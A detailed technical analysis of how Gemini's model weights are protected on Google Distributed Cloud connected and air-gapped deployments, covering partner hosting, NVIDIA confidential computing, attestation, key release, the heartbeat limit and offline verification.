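A customer that reports a fault must first make a reasonable effort to fix it. If that fails and the repair requires access, Google Cloud's July 2025 support guidelines, *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped*, require the customer to admit Google and "Google-designated individuals", including for emergency hardware repairs. Some of these people may work for the hardware's manufacturers, since the service terms refer to separate warranties from HPE, Cisco and another supplier.

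The 2024 guide lists security-cleared repair staff and support for destroying drives or whole devices as options, but it predates Gemini on GDC. Google has not documented who removes a failed disk from a Gemini server or whether anyone must destroy the disk.

Customers who operate their own systems must install each software release within 30 days of Google's notice. If Google must operate the sites that run Gemini, that deadline does not apply to them, and the service terms set no equivalent deadline for Google. A government buyer may want one in its contract, because an air-gapped machine keeps any known flaw until somebody carries in the fix.

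### Hosting by a partner

Cirrascale announced on 22 April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on GDC in its own data centers, in connected and air-gapped forms. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, gave the clearest public account of ownership in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). "Google doesn't own this hardware," he said, adding that either Cirrascale or the customer does. The customer can keep the machine in its own building or leave it with Cirrascale. The customer can also buy the machine and pay Cirrascale to run Gemini on it as a service.

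The machine is a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and Driggers said that customers never share one. When Cirrascale owns and houses it, the customer has no more physical access than to an ordinary cloud server. Google then has to worry about Cirrascale's staff instead of the customer's. Cirrascale would risk its commercial partnership with Google by stealing the weights, so theft by the company itself is less likely, but a single dishonest employee might not care about the partnership.

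Cirrascale may do more of the installation than a GDC connected customer does. According to longform.social, it takes the server from Dell and installs both GDC and Gemini itself. In Google's documented procedure for connected machines, a Google technician does the installation. Google may have delegated the task to Cirrascale, or the report may have simplified the account.

Cirrascale promises customers a team that sets up their systems and keeps them running. Its *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* also promises that customers won't have to maintain the infrastructure. Cirrascale's management software can give some users priority and allocate tokens among them. None of this shows whether Cirrascale's staff can log in to the host beneath the CVM or whether only Google can, which is the most important question to ask Cirrascale about the security of the weights.

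Driggers described two ways of updating the model. The server can connect briefly to Google over a private line, or Cirrascale can remove it, erase it and deliver another with the new version. He also said that a machine that detects tampering shuts down, marks itself and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Swaps and returns both put used servers in transit, and Driggers's statement is the only evidence that Cirrascale erases everything first. If the model exists only in volatile memory, as he also said, a server in transit holds no copy of the weights, because that memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

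Cirrascale's disconnected server doesn't clearly match either form of GDC that Google documents. Google describes a single Dell server only for GDC connected, where the CVMs shut down if the heartbeat stops. Its data sheet for GDC air-gapped describes several racks, and its contract for that product requires Google to operate any system with generative models. Cirrascale may have separate terms and a different technical design. In April 2026 Driggers expected general availability in June or July, but in mid-July Google's ordering page still listed the connected product as a preview.

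Other partners may offer something similar. Gallot named eight groups of partners, including KDDI in Japan and World Wide Technology in the United States, that help deliver Google's products to customers who need national control of their data. She did not say which of them would host Gemini.

### Customers that Google has named

The strongest evidence of use comes from Samsung SDS. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, said in the statement Sambi published that the company used Gemini to analyze sensor data to predict equipment failures and control quality. This sounds like production use, which the preview terms for GDC connected prohibited in July 2026, so Samsung SDS may be using GDC air-gapped or have its own agreement with Google.

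thenote.app's *Run Gemini anywhere, including on-premises, with Google Distributed Cloud*, a summary of Google's August 2025 announcement, lists five customers as already using Gemini on GDC:

- CSIT, a Singapore agency that works on defense and security technology
- GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency
- HTX, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other security services
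- KDDI, the Japanese telecommunications company
- Liquid C2, an African cloud and security company

"Already using" probably goes too far, since the organizations Google quoted at the time mostly described future uses. CSIT has a longer history with the platform, though. According to the 2024 guide, it had agreed to pilot GDC air-gapped, which had a different name then. KDDI is both a customer and one of Gallot's partners, so it may intend to host Gemini for other organizations.

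Gupta and Haridas named NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces, the UK Ministry of Defence, Singapore government agencies and the US Air Force as organizations that have chosen the air-gapped platform. They did not claim that any of them runs Gemini on it. Cirrascale named no Gemini customers when it announced its service.

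## Following the weights from Google to the GPU

Google has documented only part of the path that the weights take on a connected machine. Its documentation covers the CVMs, the Intel-based attestation, the network routes for attestation and model downloads, and the heartbeat. It does not explain how Google encrypts the weights, what a machine must prove before it receives the key, or whether anyone checks the GPUs. NVIDIA has published a general design that covers these missing steps, but Google may have built something different.

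### NVIDIA's reference architecture

The design is a reference architecture, a blueprint that other companies can adapt. NVIDIA calls it *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* and last updated it on 1 June 2026. NVIDIA explains in the *Introduction* that the design uses encrypted delivery, attestation and key release to let a developer install a model at a customer's site and keep exclusive control of the weights.

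NVIDIA tested a different setup from Google's. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes Dell servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The security company Fortanix supplies the attestation and key management. Google's certified machine has Intel processors and H200 GPUs. NVIDIA lists Intel TDX, the H200 and the B200 as supported, so the design could run on such a machine. NVIDIA does not list the B300.

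NVIDIA divides the work among several roles and specifies what each must not obtain. The last column of the table applies the main roles to Gemini on GDC connected and is inferred from Google's documentation.

| Role in the NVIDIA design | Controls | Must not obtain | Who fills it for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the CVM, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operating logs | Google |
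| Enterprise data owner | Which data enters, who may use the service, what the logs keep | Readable weights or model keys | Customer |
| Platform operator | Physical host, firmware, launch of the CVM, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory | Google for the host software, the customer for the hardware and local network |
| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation client, measurement tools, GPU setup | Model keys, unless it also runs key release | Probably Google |
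| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, verification policy, key store | Administration of the host or CVM | Probably Google |

NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* describes a parallel version for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In that version, the model provider is responsible for running verification and key release, or for hiring someone to do so. Google probably runs them itself.

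Google holds more of these roles than NVIDIA's design recommends for one organization. NVIDIA's design keeps the model provider out of the customer's infrastructure, but Google manages the host software on a connected machine. This makes the weights safer, because a dishonest customer must first get past software that Google controls. It is worse for the customer, who cannot count on an independent organization to check Google's work.

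### What each company documents

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps from encrypted model to running service. The table compares NVIDIA's general design with what Google has published about Gemini. Where the middle column is marked "nothing specific", any statement about Gemini is an inference.

| Step | Google Cloud on GDC connected | NVIDIA on such systems in general |
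|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | A network route for model downloads | The provider encrypts the weights before delivery |
| 2. Start of the CVM | Models run in CVMs | The operator starts an image that the provider built |
| 3. Processor report | Intel-based remote attestation | The report contains a fresh random number |
| 4. GPU report | Nothing specific | The GPU supplies its own signed report |
| 5. Verification | A network route to an attestation service | The verifier compares both reports with approved values |
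| 6. Key release | Nothing specific | The key goes only to a CVM that passed |
| 7. Decryption | CVMs protect the weights in use | The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory |
| 8. Transfer to the GPU | Nothing specific | The transfer is encrypted |
| 9. Inference | CVMs answer requests on the local network | Weights are readable only in protected processor and GPU memory |
| 10. Shutdown | CVMs shut down if the heartbeat fails for too long | The CVM removes temporary readable files |

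### Download and storage

The customer's administrator starts a deployment with a command that names the model, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*. The administrator never handles a model file. Google has not documented whether the command triggers the download or the weights are already on the machine.

The download passes through the customer's firewall. Google Cloud lists model downloads, the attestation service and part of Google's remote management in one entry, with the same network addresses and port. A customer who blocked downloads by address would also cut off attestation, and the CVMs would soon stop. The entry also includes a "recitation check service", which Google does not explain there. Its name suggests that it examines the model's answers, so customers should ask what it receives.

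The customer can record everything that crosses its network. The port is the standard one for encrypted web traffic, so a recording should be useless without the keys. But this encryption ends at the program that receives the weights. If that program ran on the host, outside the CVM, anyone who had taken over the host could read the weights as they arrived.

Google could prevent this in two ways. It could encrypt the model files, as NVIDIA recommends, so the host handles only ciphertext. Or the CVM could fetch the weights directly from Google after passing attestation, over a connection that ends inside the CVM. Google has not published which method it uses, but without one of them it would fail in its stated aim of protecting the weights.

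Six of the machine's drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, store data for the CVMs. If they hold encrypted model files, an attacker could alter a file to try to change the model's behavior. To detect this, NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires a digest, a short fingerprint of the file that the CVM can check before using it.

### Starting the CVM

Google documents that Gemini runs in CVMs, but not what else they contain. In the general design, NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the contents to the program that runs the model and the few components it needs to start, attest and report its health. The design also disables remote login, so even the platform operator cannot open a session.

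Whoever controls the host can still choose what to start, so a dishonest administrator could add a program that copies the weights or replace the virtual firmware with a version that permits debugging. The hardware does not prevent such a CVM from starting, but the change shows in its measurement, which covers the software from the first program that loads to the model server. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that a CVM also be denied the key if someone changes its launch settings, such as the number of virtual processors. Without the key, the altered CVM can run but contains no readable weights.

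### The report from the Intel processor

The processor then produces a signed report on the CVM. Google's documentation of this step is confusing because it attributes the attestation to Intel SGX, while the installation requirements refer to Intel TDX. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Lenovo Press's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* explains that TDX uses SGX for remote attestation. A small program protected by SGX signs the report on the CVM, so both names refer to the same process.

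The signature is useful only if the verifier can tell that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel processor. Intel issues certificates that prove this through its Provisioning Certification Service. The customer must subscribe to the service and give Google the two access keys for its account. These keys work like passwords for the service and cannot sign a report or decrypt the weights, so they don't help the customer steal the weights. If the customer let the subscription lapse, attestation might fail, which would stop the model without exposing the weights.

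An administrator who controls the host can delay or discard the report but, as in the hospital example, cannot alter or reuse it. The remaining danger is that someone extracts a signing key from the processor, which requires a design flaw or a physical attack.

Google Cloud states that attestation covers both the CVMs and the software environment that hosts them. If so, Google can detect changes to its host software, which would warn it earlier than checking the CVMs alone. The certified machine includes a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that records which software a computer started. Google may use this chip to check the host software, but has not said so.

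### The GPU's identity and signed report

A genuine CVM could still send the weights to a fake or altered GPU. NVIDIA's design therefore requires each GPU to identify itself and report its state.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed independent account of how confidential computing works on the H100. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied NVIDIA's patents and public code and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU. They tested a single H100 with AMD processors. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation, so its identity checks probably work similarly.

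During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe five certificates that connect this key to NVIDIA:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The GPU signs this certificate with its device identity key.
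2. The device identity certificate vouches for the individual GPU.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the GPU's identity certificate.
4. The model certificate links that authority to the root.
5. The root certificate is NVIDIA's own, on which the whole chain depends.

The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate rather than the driver's, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain of forged certificates. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked.

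Next, the GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also lists the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch a signed list of correct fingerprints from NVIDIA. The verifier then compares them with those in the report. If they match, software in the CVM can mark the GPU as ready for work.

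These checks address several attacks by someone who controls the host. An imitation GPU fails because it has no identity key that can be traced to NVIDIA. A genuine GPU either rejects unapproved firmware because the signature is wrong or reports measurements that do not match. The host could also assign the CVM a genuine GPU with confidential computing switched off, but NVIDIA's acceptance tests require that the key not be released in that case.

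Google's documentation for GDC connected does not mention GPU attestation. SiliconANGLE reported that the platform supports confidential computing on GPUs, but Google may not require it for every key release. The firewall rules also leave it unclear whether Google checks the GPUs. They include a route to Intel and several to Google, but none to NVIDIA, whose revocation service and lists of fingerprints the verifier needs. Intel notes that even a verifier that runs locally depends on NVIDIA for these data. If Google does check the GPUs, it probably either gets the data from NVIDIA through its own servers or supplies stored copies with its software.

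A buyer should ask Google whether it releases the key only after every GPU that will receive weights has passed attestation. Without that requirement, an attacker might be able to attach a device that accepts the weights and copies them.

The answer may also depend on how Google divides the eight GPUs. Google refers to several CVMs on one machine, which could mean one for each GPU. In the B200 mode described in NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580, each CVM gets exactly one GPU. A model too large for one GPU would need a CVM with several, and those GPUs would exchange intermediate results over NVLink. NVIDIA documents NVLink encryption for the B200 and B300 but not the H200. The weights would mostly stay on the GPU that loaded them, so NVLink traffic on an H200 machine would mainly expose the customer's data.

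### Verification and key release

NVIDIA's general sequence works like the hospital example, except that the evidence also covers the GPU. It also uses a separate program, the key broker, which confirms the verifier's result and the requester's identity before sending the key.

NVIDIA's version for containers adds an intermediate step in which the verifier can pass the evidence to Intel's and NVIDIA's own attestation services. If the evidence passes their checks, the CVM receives a token, a temporary digital pass that it exchanges for the key. The organization that stores the key therefore doesn't need expertise in every chip.

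According to NVIDIA, the verifier must reject:

- old evidence
- unexpected firmware or an unexpected CVM
- security features that someone has switched off
- revoked certificates or reference data
- a GPU in an unapproved state

NVIDIA's virtual-machine design places the key store at the customer's site, and the model provider sets its policy. But the firewall rules for Google's connected product direct attestation traffic to Google's network, so Google probably checks each machine from its own servers and keeps the key there until the machine passes. If this is right, the customer has no key server on site to attack, and Google can change its policy immediately when someone discovers a flaw.

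The customer can interrupt the exchange, but that only prevents the machine from getting the key. Google employees are best placed to misuse this step. An employee who could add a malicious program's measurement to the approved list could get the key released to the wrong CVM. NVIDIA does not claim protection against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. It separates that job from administering the host, so that one person cannot both alter a machine and approve the alteration. Google would have to enforce this separation among its own staff, and has not published whether it does.

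Updates create a similar opportunity. Every legitimate change to the CVM's software changes its measurement, so someone must regularly approve new values. NVIDIA requires this approval before the new version can receive production keys. A careless reviewer could approve the measurement of a version that contains a harmful change.

### Decryption and transfer to the GPU

With the key, the CVM can decrypt the weights into its own memory, which the host cannot read. NVIDIA allows the CVM to write the weights to disk only in encrypted form, and only if the model provider's policy permits it.

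The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly. The weights must cross PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU, which passes through parts of the machine that the design treats as untrusted. The CVM and the GPU therefore need shared keys. Gu and colleagues describe how the NVIDIA driver in the CVM and a processor in the GPU agree on a master secret when they start a session, then derive 44 session keys from it. Of these, 32 are for the copy engines, which move large amounts of data. Traffic to the GPU and traffic from it use different keys.

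A block of weights would then travel as follows:

1. Software in the CVM encrypts the block with a session key.
2. It places the encrypted block in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the CVM and the GPU can reach.
3. A copy engine fetches the block and checks that nobody has altered it.
4. The copy engine decrypts the block into a protected region of the GPU's memory.

The host can read the staging buffer but finds only encrypted data. If it changes a block, the check in the third step fails. Resending an old block also fails, because both sides advance a counter with every message and the old block no longer matches.

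This sequence is less certain for the weights than for some other traffic. Weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs, and outsiders cannot inspect parts of CUDA. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request the session keys that this method needs, but they could not observe the encryption. They classed the security of this path as unknown and called their description of it reasoned speculation. On the paths they could inspect, bulk data was encrypted, but some information about the commands was not. NVIDIA's account of encrypted transfer is therefore plausible, but the researchers could not confirm it for weights on the H100.

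### Inference and shutdown

During inference, the GPU holds the weights in readable form. Their protection then depends on controlling access to the GPU's memory, which is in the same package as the chip.

Normally, an administrator of the host can read and change a GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that govern how it works. Confidential mode activates a barrier against this. To test it, Gu and colleagues read all the roughly 4.2 million register positions the host can address. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and because NVIDIA has not published what they mean, outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything useful. The barrier also blocks the host from the protected region that contains the weights.

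The customer's users reach the model only through its endpoints, which return answers and have no command for reading the weights. An error in the model server could still expose something.

Error logs need similar care, because a copy of the program's memory saved after a crash could contain weights. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* makes the model provider responsible for keeping secrets out of debugging records. Operators get health and load metrics, but no prompts, weights or keys.

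When the CVM shuts down, it should delete any temporary readable files. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's security processor can reset the GPU, delete the session keys and wipe the memory before the host can see it again. Someone could prevent an orderly shutdown by cutting the power, but they would gain little in NVIDIA's design, because readable weights exist only in volatile memory and any temporary files are in the CVM's protected storage.

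Driggers of Cirrascale said that the model is only in memory, a statement longform.social also reported. This would fit a design in which the CVM downloads the weights each time it starts, or one in which the drives contain encrypted files and only memory contains readable weights. Google has not documented which is true for a connected machine.

### The heartbeat

The weights may stay in memory for weeks after a successful attestation, so on GDC connected the attestation service maintains the heartbeat. The CVMs shut down if the heartbeat is missing for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

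The limit applies to consecutive minutes offline, so availability depends heavily on how long each outage lasts. Suppose a customer's internet connection works 99.9 percent of the time, which leaves it down for about 526 minutes a year. If this happens as one outage, the model runs for the first 30 minutes and then stops for about 496, plus the time it needs to restart. If it happens as 526 separate one-minute outages, the model never stops.

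Intermediate cases are less obvious because every shutdown adds a restart. Google has not published how long a restart takes, so the last column assumes one hour, purely for illustration. The table also assumes that all outages within each row are equally long.

| Outages in the year | Length of each | Shutdowns | Minutes stopped, without restarts | Minutes stopped, with one-hour restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
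| 1 | 526 minutes | 1 | 496 | 556 |
| 10 | 52.6 minutes | 10 | 226 | 826 |
| 17 | 30.9 minutes | 17 | 16 | 1,036 |
| 18 | 29.2 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 526 | 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen outages just over the limit would be the worst of these cases, while 18 slightly shorter ones would do no harm. How long a restart takes depends mainly on where the weights are. If the machine had to download them again at one gigabit per second, the minimum speed Google requires, each terabyte would take about two hours and 13 minutes. Loading encrypted files from the machine's own drives would be much faster.

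A customer who needs the model continuously should therefore have a second internet connection that takes over within half an hour. Google recommends connecting the machine to the local network through two ports, but this doesn't help if the building's only outside line fails. The heartbeat could also stop while the line is working, for example because of an error in the firewall rules.

The limit helps protect the weights by restricting how long a machine can run while disconnected from Google. If a customer disconnects it, whether to hide tampering or to keep using Gemini after a contract ends, the CVMs shut down after about half an hour and the readable weights should disappear from memory. Google can presumably also stop a machine it no longer trusts by refusing to continue the heartbeat. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider can disable a key, which makes the next start fail.

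The limit does little against someone who can already read the weights. The eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total (141 each). Copying all of that memory through one of the machine's 100-gigabit network ports would take about 90 seconds at full speed. The thief could leave the machine connected, and the heartbeat could continue during the theft. Shutting the machine down later would not affect copied weights or a stolen decryption key.

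Google has not published two details that determine how much continuing assurance it gets. The first is whether each heartbeat includes a new signed report from the hardware. If it only reports that the machine is still online, a machine altered after the first attestation could continue to pass. The second is which software enforces the 30-minute limit. Software inside the CVM would be safer, because attestation covers it. If the host software had to shut down the CVMs, an attacker who controlled the host might leave them running.

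### How failures show

Most failures along this path stop the model and leave the weights encrypted, which NVIDIA calls failing closed. The table compares the signals in NVIDIA's design with what Google tells customers of GDC connected.

| Failure | Signal in the NVIDIA design | Google Cloud on GDC connected |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attestation | A denial that gives the reason, such as a wrong measurement | Contact the Google representative |
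| Refused key | A denial that identifies the key, the policy version and the requester | Nothing specific |
| GPU not in confidential mode | An error on the host or in the CVM, or a denial that names the GPU's state | Nothing specific |
| Unsupported hardware or settings | A refusal to start that names the missing setting | Gemini does not run on machines that Google has not certified |
| Lost heartbeat | Operators monitor heartbeats in the Fortanix version | CVMs shut down after more than 30 minutes |

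A Google customer may see little more than an endpoint that has stopped responding. Google Cloud advises customers to contact Google in that case. The intermittent deployment fault in the preview could cause the same symptom, so the customer can't easily tell an ordinary fault from a security failure.

Attestation can fail without an attack, for example because reference data are missing or expired. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, verification also fails if the GPU's certificate chain does not contain exactly five certificates, in which case NVIDIA suggests reinstalling the driver or trying another version. If software marks the GPU as not ready after attestation, the driver fails to load, and NVIDIA states that only resetting the whole virtual machine can fix this.

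People are tempted to bypass the checks when a failure is urgent. NVIDIA's rules allow the platform operator to restart or replace a CVM in an emergency, but doing so does not give the operator the key. If the repair changes a measured component, the key is released again only after someone has reviewed and approved the new measurement.

A buyer who wants more than written assurances could also ask Google to run NVIDIA's acceptance tests. Using a harmless test key, Google could show that an approved CVM receives the key and that an altered one does not. It could then run one test with a GPU switched out of confidential mode and another with the key disabled before a restart. The GPU test would be the most informative because it would show whether Gemini's key release depends on the GPU at all.

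## Checking an air-gapped site that cannot contact Google

According to Google Cloud, GDC connected needs a constant internet connection for attestation, and the model soon stops without the heartbeat signal. GDC air-gapped has no such connection, but Google declared Gemini generally available on it first. If confidential computing protects the weights there, something on site must check the machine and release the key on Google's behalf. Google has not published whether this happens or how it works.

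### What Google has documented for air-gapped sites

The clearest statement is still the one from August 2025, in which Google wrote that the platform supports confidential computing, but not that Gemini uses it. Google's documentation for the air-gapped product does not settle whether Gemini does. The front page for GDC connected lists a guide to protecting model weights. The equivalent page, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*, lists guides to redundant workloads, Oracle databases and AI development, but nothing on CVMs, attestation or weights. The product overview, the data sheet for the racks and Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* do not mention confidential computing either. The compliance document, last reviewed on 20 April 2026, lists the services covered by a US Defense Department authorization. They include Gemini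 Pro, Gemini Flash, a key management service and hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices for storing keys.

This omission does not prove that the protection is missing. The compliance list covers services, not hardware features, and Google may share details about hardware only with customers who hold security clearances. But Google has been willing to ship other proprietary models to air-gapped sites without confidential GPUs. According to the Google Cloud data sheet, Google's translation, text-recognition and speech models can run there on the A100, a GPU that NVIDIA does not list as supported in its design for protecting models. Those models are worth much less than Gemini, so Google may treat Gemini differently.

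| Question | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Does Gemini run in a CVM? | Yes | Not documented; the platform supports it |
| Who verifies the machine? | An attestation service reached over the internet, probably Google's own | Not documented |
| Where is the key to the weights? | Not documented; probably with Google until attestation succeeds | Not documented; if the weights are encrypted, probably on site |
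| What happens if Google withdraws its consent? | Google can presumably end the heartbeat, which stops the CVMs | Someone on site has to act |

### How an offline check can work

A server can produce its signed attestation report without the internet, because the Intel program that signs the report runs on the same machine as the CVM. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, any party can verify the report and choose which checks to make. But the verifier needs data from Intel and NVIDIA, and some of that data expires.

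Intel documents a procedure for air-gapped sites, and NVIDIA describes the equivalent for its GPUs in less detail. Together they would work roughly as follows:

1. Staff run an Intel tool on the server. It saves a file called the platform manifest, which describes the processors and contains their shared keys in a form that only Intel's registration service can decrypt.
2. They carry the file to a computer with internet access, which sends it to Intel. If the processors are genuine, Intel returns a certificate for the machine.
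3. The same computer downloads Intel's lists of revoked certificates and its data on which firmware versions are secure. Staff also obtain NVIDIA's reference fingerprints and revocation data for the GPUs.
4. Staff carry everything back and load it into a local cache.
5. When the CVM starts, a verifier on site sends it a fresh random number. The verifier then checks the processor and GPU reports against the cached data and a list of approved measurements.
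6. If everything matches, a key store on site releases the key to the CVM.

The first two steps are awkward at a classified site, because a file must leave a machine that may have held secrets. Google could avoid this for new racks by having the hardware provider register the processors before delivery. But Intel requires a new registration after someone adds or replaces a processor or resets its keys, and after some firmware security updates, so a repair could require another file to leave the building.

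The GPU verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* runs locally but still gets its reference fingerprints and certificate status online. For disconnected sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores both on the premises. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access to it requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Google has not said whether it uses Trust Outpost, has built its own cache, or checks the GPUs at air-gapped sites at all.

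### Who runs the verifier and holds the key

At an air-gapped site, the verifier has to be in the same building as the machine it checks, while a connected machine can use a verifier far away from anyone who might want to defeat its checks. Someone who controlled the on-site verifier could approve a program that copies the weights, and someone who controlled the key store could take the key directly.

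In NVIDIA's design, the on-site key store follows the model provider's policy, but the customer controls the infrastructure around it. This works only if the customer cannot use that control to change the policy, so the key store needs protection from the people who run the infrastructure.

Running the key store in a TEE too is one way to provide that protection. Fortanix built its key manager to run entirely inside Intel SGX and publishes instructions for attesting the key manager offline. Offline attestation of a key store is therefore already a commercial practice, at least on Intel processors.

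Google could also store the Gemini key in an HSM. The air-gapped racks use a cluster of three Thales HSMs, but Google Cloud describes them as protecting the customer's data at rest with keys that the customer manages. That arrangement would not protect the weights from the customer, so a Gemini key in the same cluster would need a separate partition that the customer's administrators could not open. Alternatively, Google could keep the key off the site and have one of its operators bring it on a hardware token whenever the model restarts. This would give Google back some control, but every unplanned restart would have to wait for the operator.

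Google has documented none of these arrangements. A buyer or assessor should ask who can change the list of approved measurements and who can open the key store, and whether either task requires two people from different organizations.

### What Google loses without a connection

First, an air-gapped site cannot fetch new revocation data as soon as Intel publishes it. Intel's verification data currently expire 30 days after download. Suppose staff download them on 1 March, and on 3 March Intel revokes the certificate of a processor whose signing key has leaked. The air-gapped verifier could accept forged reports signed with that key until 31 March, whereas a connected verifier could get the new revocation list the same day. The difference is smaller if the connected site does not refresh its data promptly, because Intel requires online production systems to use a cache too, and the cached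 data may be just as old.

The verifier's strictness determines what happens on day 31. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires a test that a machine with expired data does not receive the key. A site that follows this rule needs fresh data delivered at least every 30 days, or Gemini may not start again after a power cut. A military site that may be unreachable for months would have a strong reason to relax the rule, which would leave revoked hardware trusted for longer.

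A dishonest administrator cannot alter the revocation lists, because Intel signs them, but could make an expired list look current by turning back the verifier's clock. Google Cloud requires customers to supply the time source for its portable air-gapped appliance. If Google relied on expiry dates to protect the weights at larger sites, it would need a clock that the customer cannot change.

Google also loses the ability to stop the model remotely by ending the heartbeat or refusing the key, and this loss probably matters more. An air-gapped machine that has everything it needs to start can keep running Gemini for as long as the hardware lasts. To stop it, Google would have to send someone to remove the key or rely on its operators already on site.

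The same problem applies to software versions. If Google found a flaw in the CVM's software that leaked the weights, it could immediately refuse the key to that version on connected machines, but an air-gapped site would keep approving the version until someone delivered a new list. An owner who wanted to exploit the flaw could refuse the delivery.

Google could recover part of this control by making the key store withhold the key unless it receives a renewal file signed by Google, for example every 60 days. Intel's 30-day limit does not give Google this control because customers can get Intel's data themselves. Google has not said whether it uses renewals, and some customers would object to them. A defense ministry that buys a disconnected system partly to be independent of a foreign company may not accept one that stops working if the company stops sending files.

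Google is also less likely to find out about an attack. NVIDIA says its design sends a record of every attestation and key-release decision to a security monitoring system. At an air-gapped site, that system is on the premises too. Lagonsin reported in October 2026 that Google was expanding such monitoring through an integration with Elastic Security, a threat-detection product. Repeated failed key requests would be a useful warning, but only if whoever reads the records is willing to tell Google.

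### What the Secret and Top Secret authorizations assess

Shirodkar supported his claim that the air-gapped product offers "the highest levels of security" by citing its authorization for US government Secret and Top Secret missions. Palmer announced the two main authorizations. In April 2024, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the platform could host Secret and Top Secret work for the intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Defense Department. FedScoop's *Google gets authorization to work with top-secret intelligence, defense data* also reported this. In May 2025, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* (Palmer, 2025) announced authorization at Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's level for Secret data in the cloud.

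Palmer also wrote in May 2025 that Gemini was "available now" at both levels, three months before Google declared general availability. Shirodkar's April 2025 statement that Gemini "is available" on the air-gapped product may therefore have been accurate for US government customers, even though other customers had to wait.

The Defense Information Systems Agency issues the IL6 authorization after a formal assessment. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, the department's requirements build on FedRAMP, the US government's standard security program for cloud services. Assessors check only the FedRAMP requirements at the lowest level, and higher levels add the department's own requirements.

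These requirements are meant to protect the government's information. Palmer's 2024 account of the platform's security covers supply chain checks for software and hardware, encryption of data at rest and in transit, limited access rights, a security team, and customer-managed keys. It does not mention data in use. Google Cloud's guidance for running the portable appliance at IL5, one level lower, has the same emphasis. The customer must manage passwords and disk keys, review logs, control who touches the hardware, and wipe or destroy old drives.

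Gemini is on the IL6 list, so the authorization covers its use with Secret data, but the listing does not show that anyone tested whether the site's owner could copy the weights. The assessors work for the same government as the customer, so they have little reason to examine whether that government could steal them. The published material gives no sign that they did, although the detailed assessments are not public.

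The authorization may also cover a different physical setup from the one a private buyer plans. Palmer wrote that GDC can operate in Google's own data centers or at forward locations, and described the isolated platform as "physically located and managed by Google". If a US agency uses Gemini in a building that Google controls, the weights never leave Google's custody. A foreign ministry or a bank that keeps the racks in its own basement cannot assume that the authorization applies to that arrangement.

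### Custody in place of remote checks

Even without a documented technical check, an air-gapped site has protections that many connected sites lack. Nobody can steal the weights over the internet, so a thief has to get them out of a guarded building, probably on a drive, past people who are watching for that kind of theft. This reduces the risk to Google from criminals, foreign intelligence services and a single dishonest employee of the customer.

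It also helps that Google supplies the hardware. According to Palmer, a dedicated team examines selected components for vulnerabilities. Google could also record the identity of every processor and GPU before delivery. A local verifier would then reject any other device, and Google's operators could notice it.

These measures are less effective if the site's owner wants the weights. The guards work for the owner, whose government may also have vetted the operators. An intelligence agency could order the guards to admit its own technicians at night. The operators would be the main obstacle, but they cannot watch every machine all the time. Google's protection then depends on the hardware resisting attackers with physical access, and on the owner having more to lose than to gain from a theft.

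Palmer listed translation, speech and text-recognition models for the portable appliance, but not Gemini. Google may not want Gemini on hardware it cannot supervise. The customer has sole custody of the appliance and must remove the drives before returning it for maintenance, so Google couldn't inspect them for signs of copying. A simpler explanation is that a rugged case has too little room and power for the GPUs Gemini needs.

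### Delivering patches and new models

In August 2025, Google promised customers "zero-touch" updates for Gemini. At an air-gapped site this cannot be literally true, because someone has to carry the update in. Google Cloud's procedure for the racks is to download the software on a connected computer, copy it to a portable drive and compare its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, after the transfer. A checksum detects accidental damage, but it detects deliberate tampering only if the correct value arrives by a route the attacker does not control.

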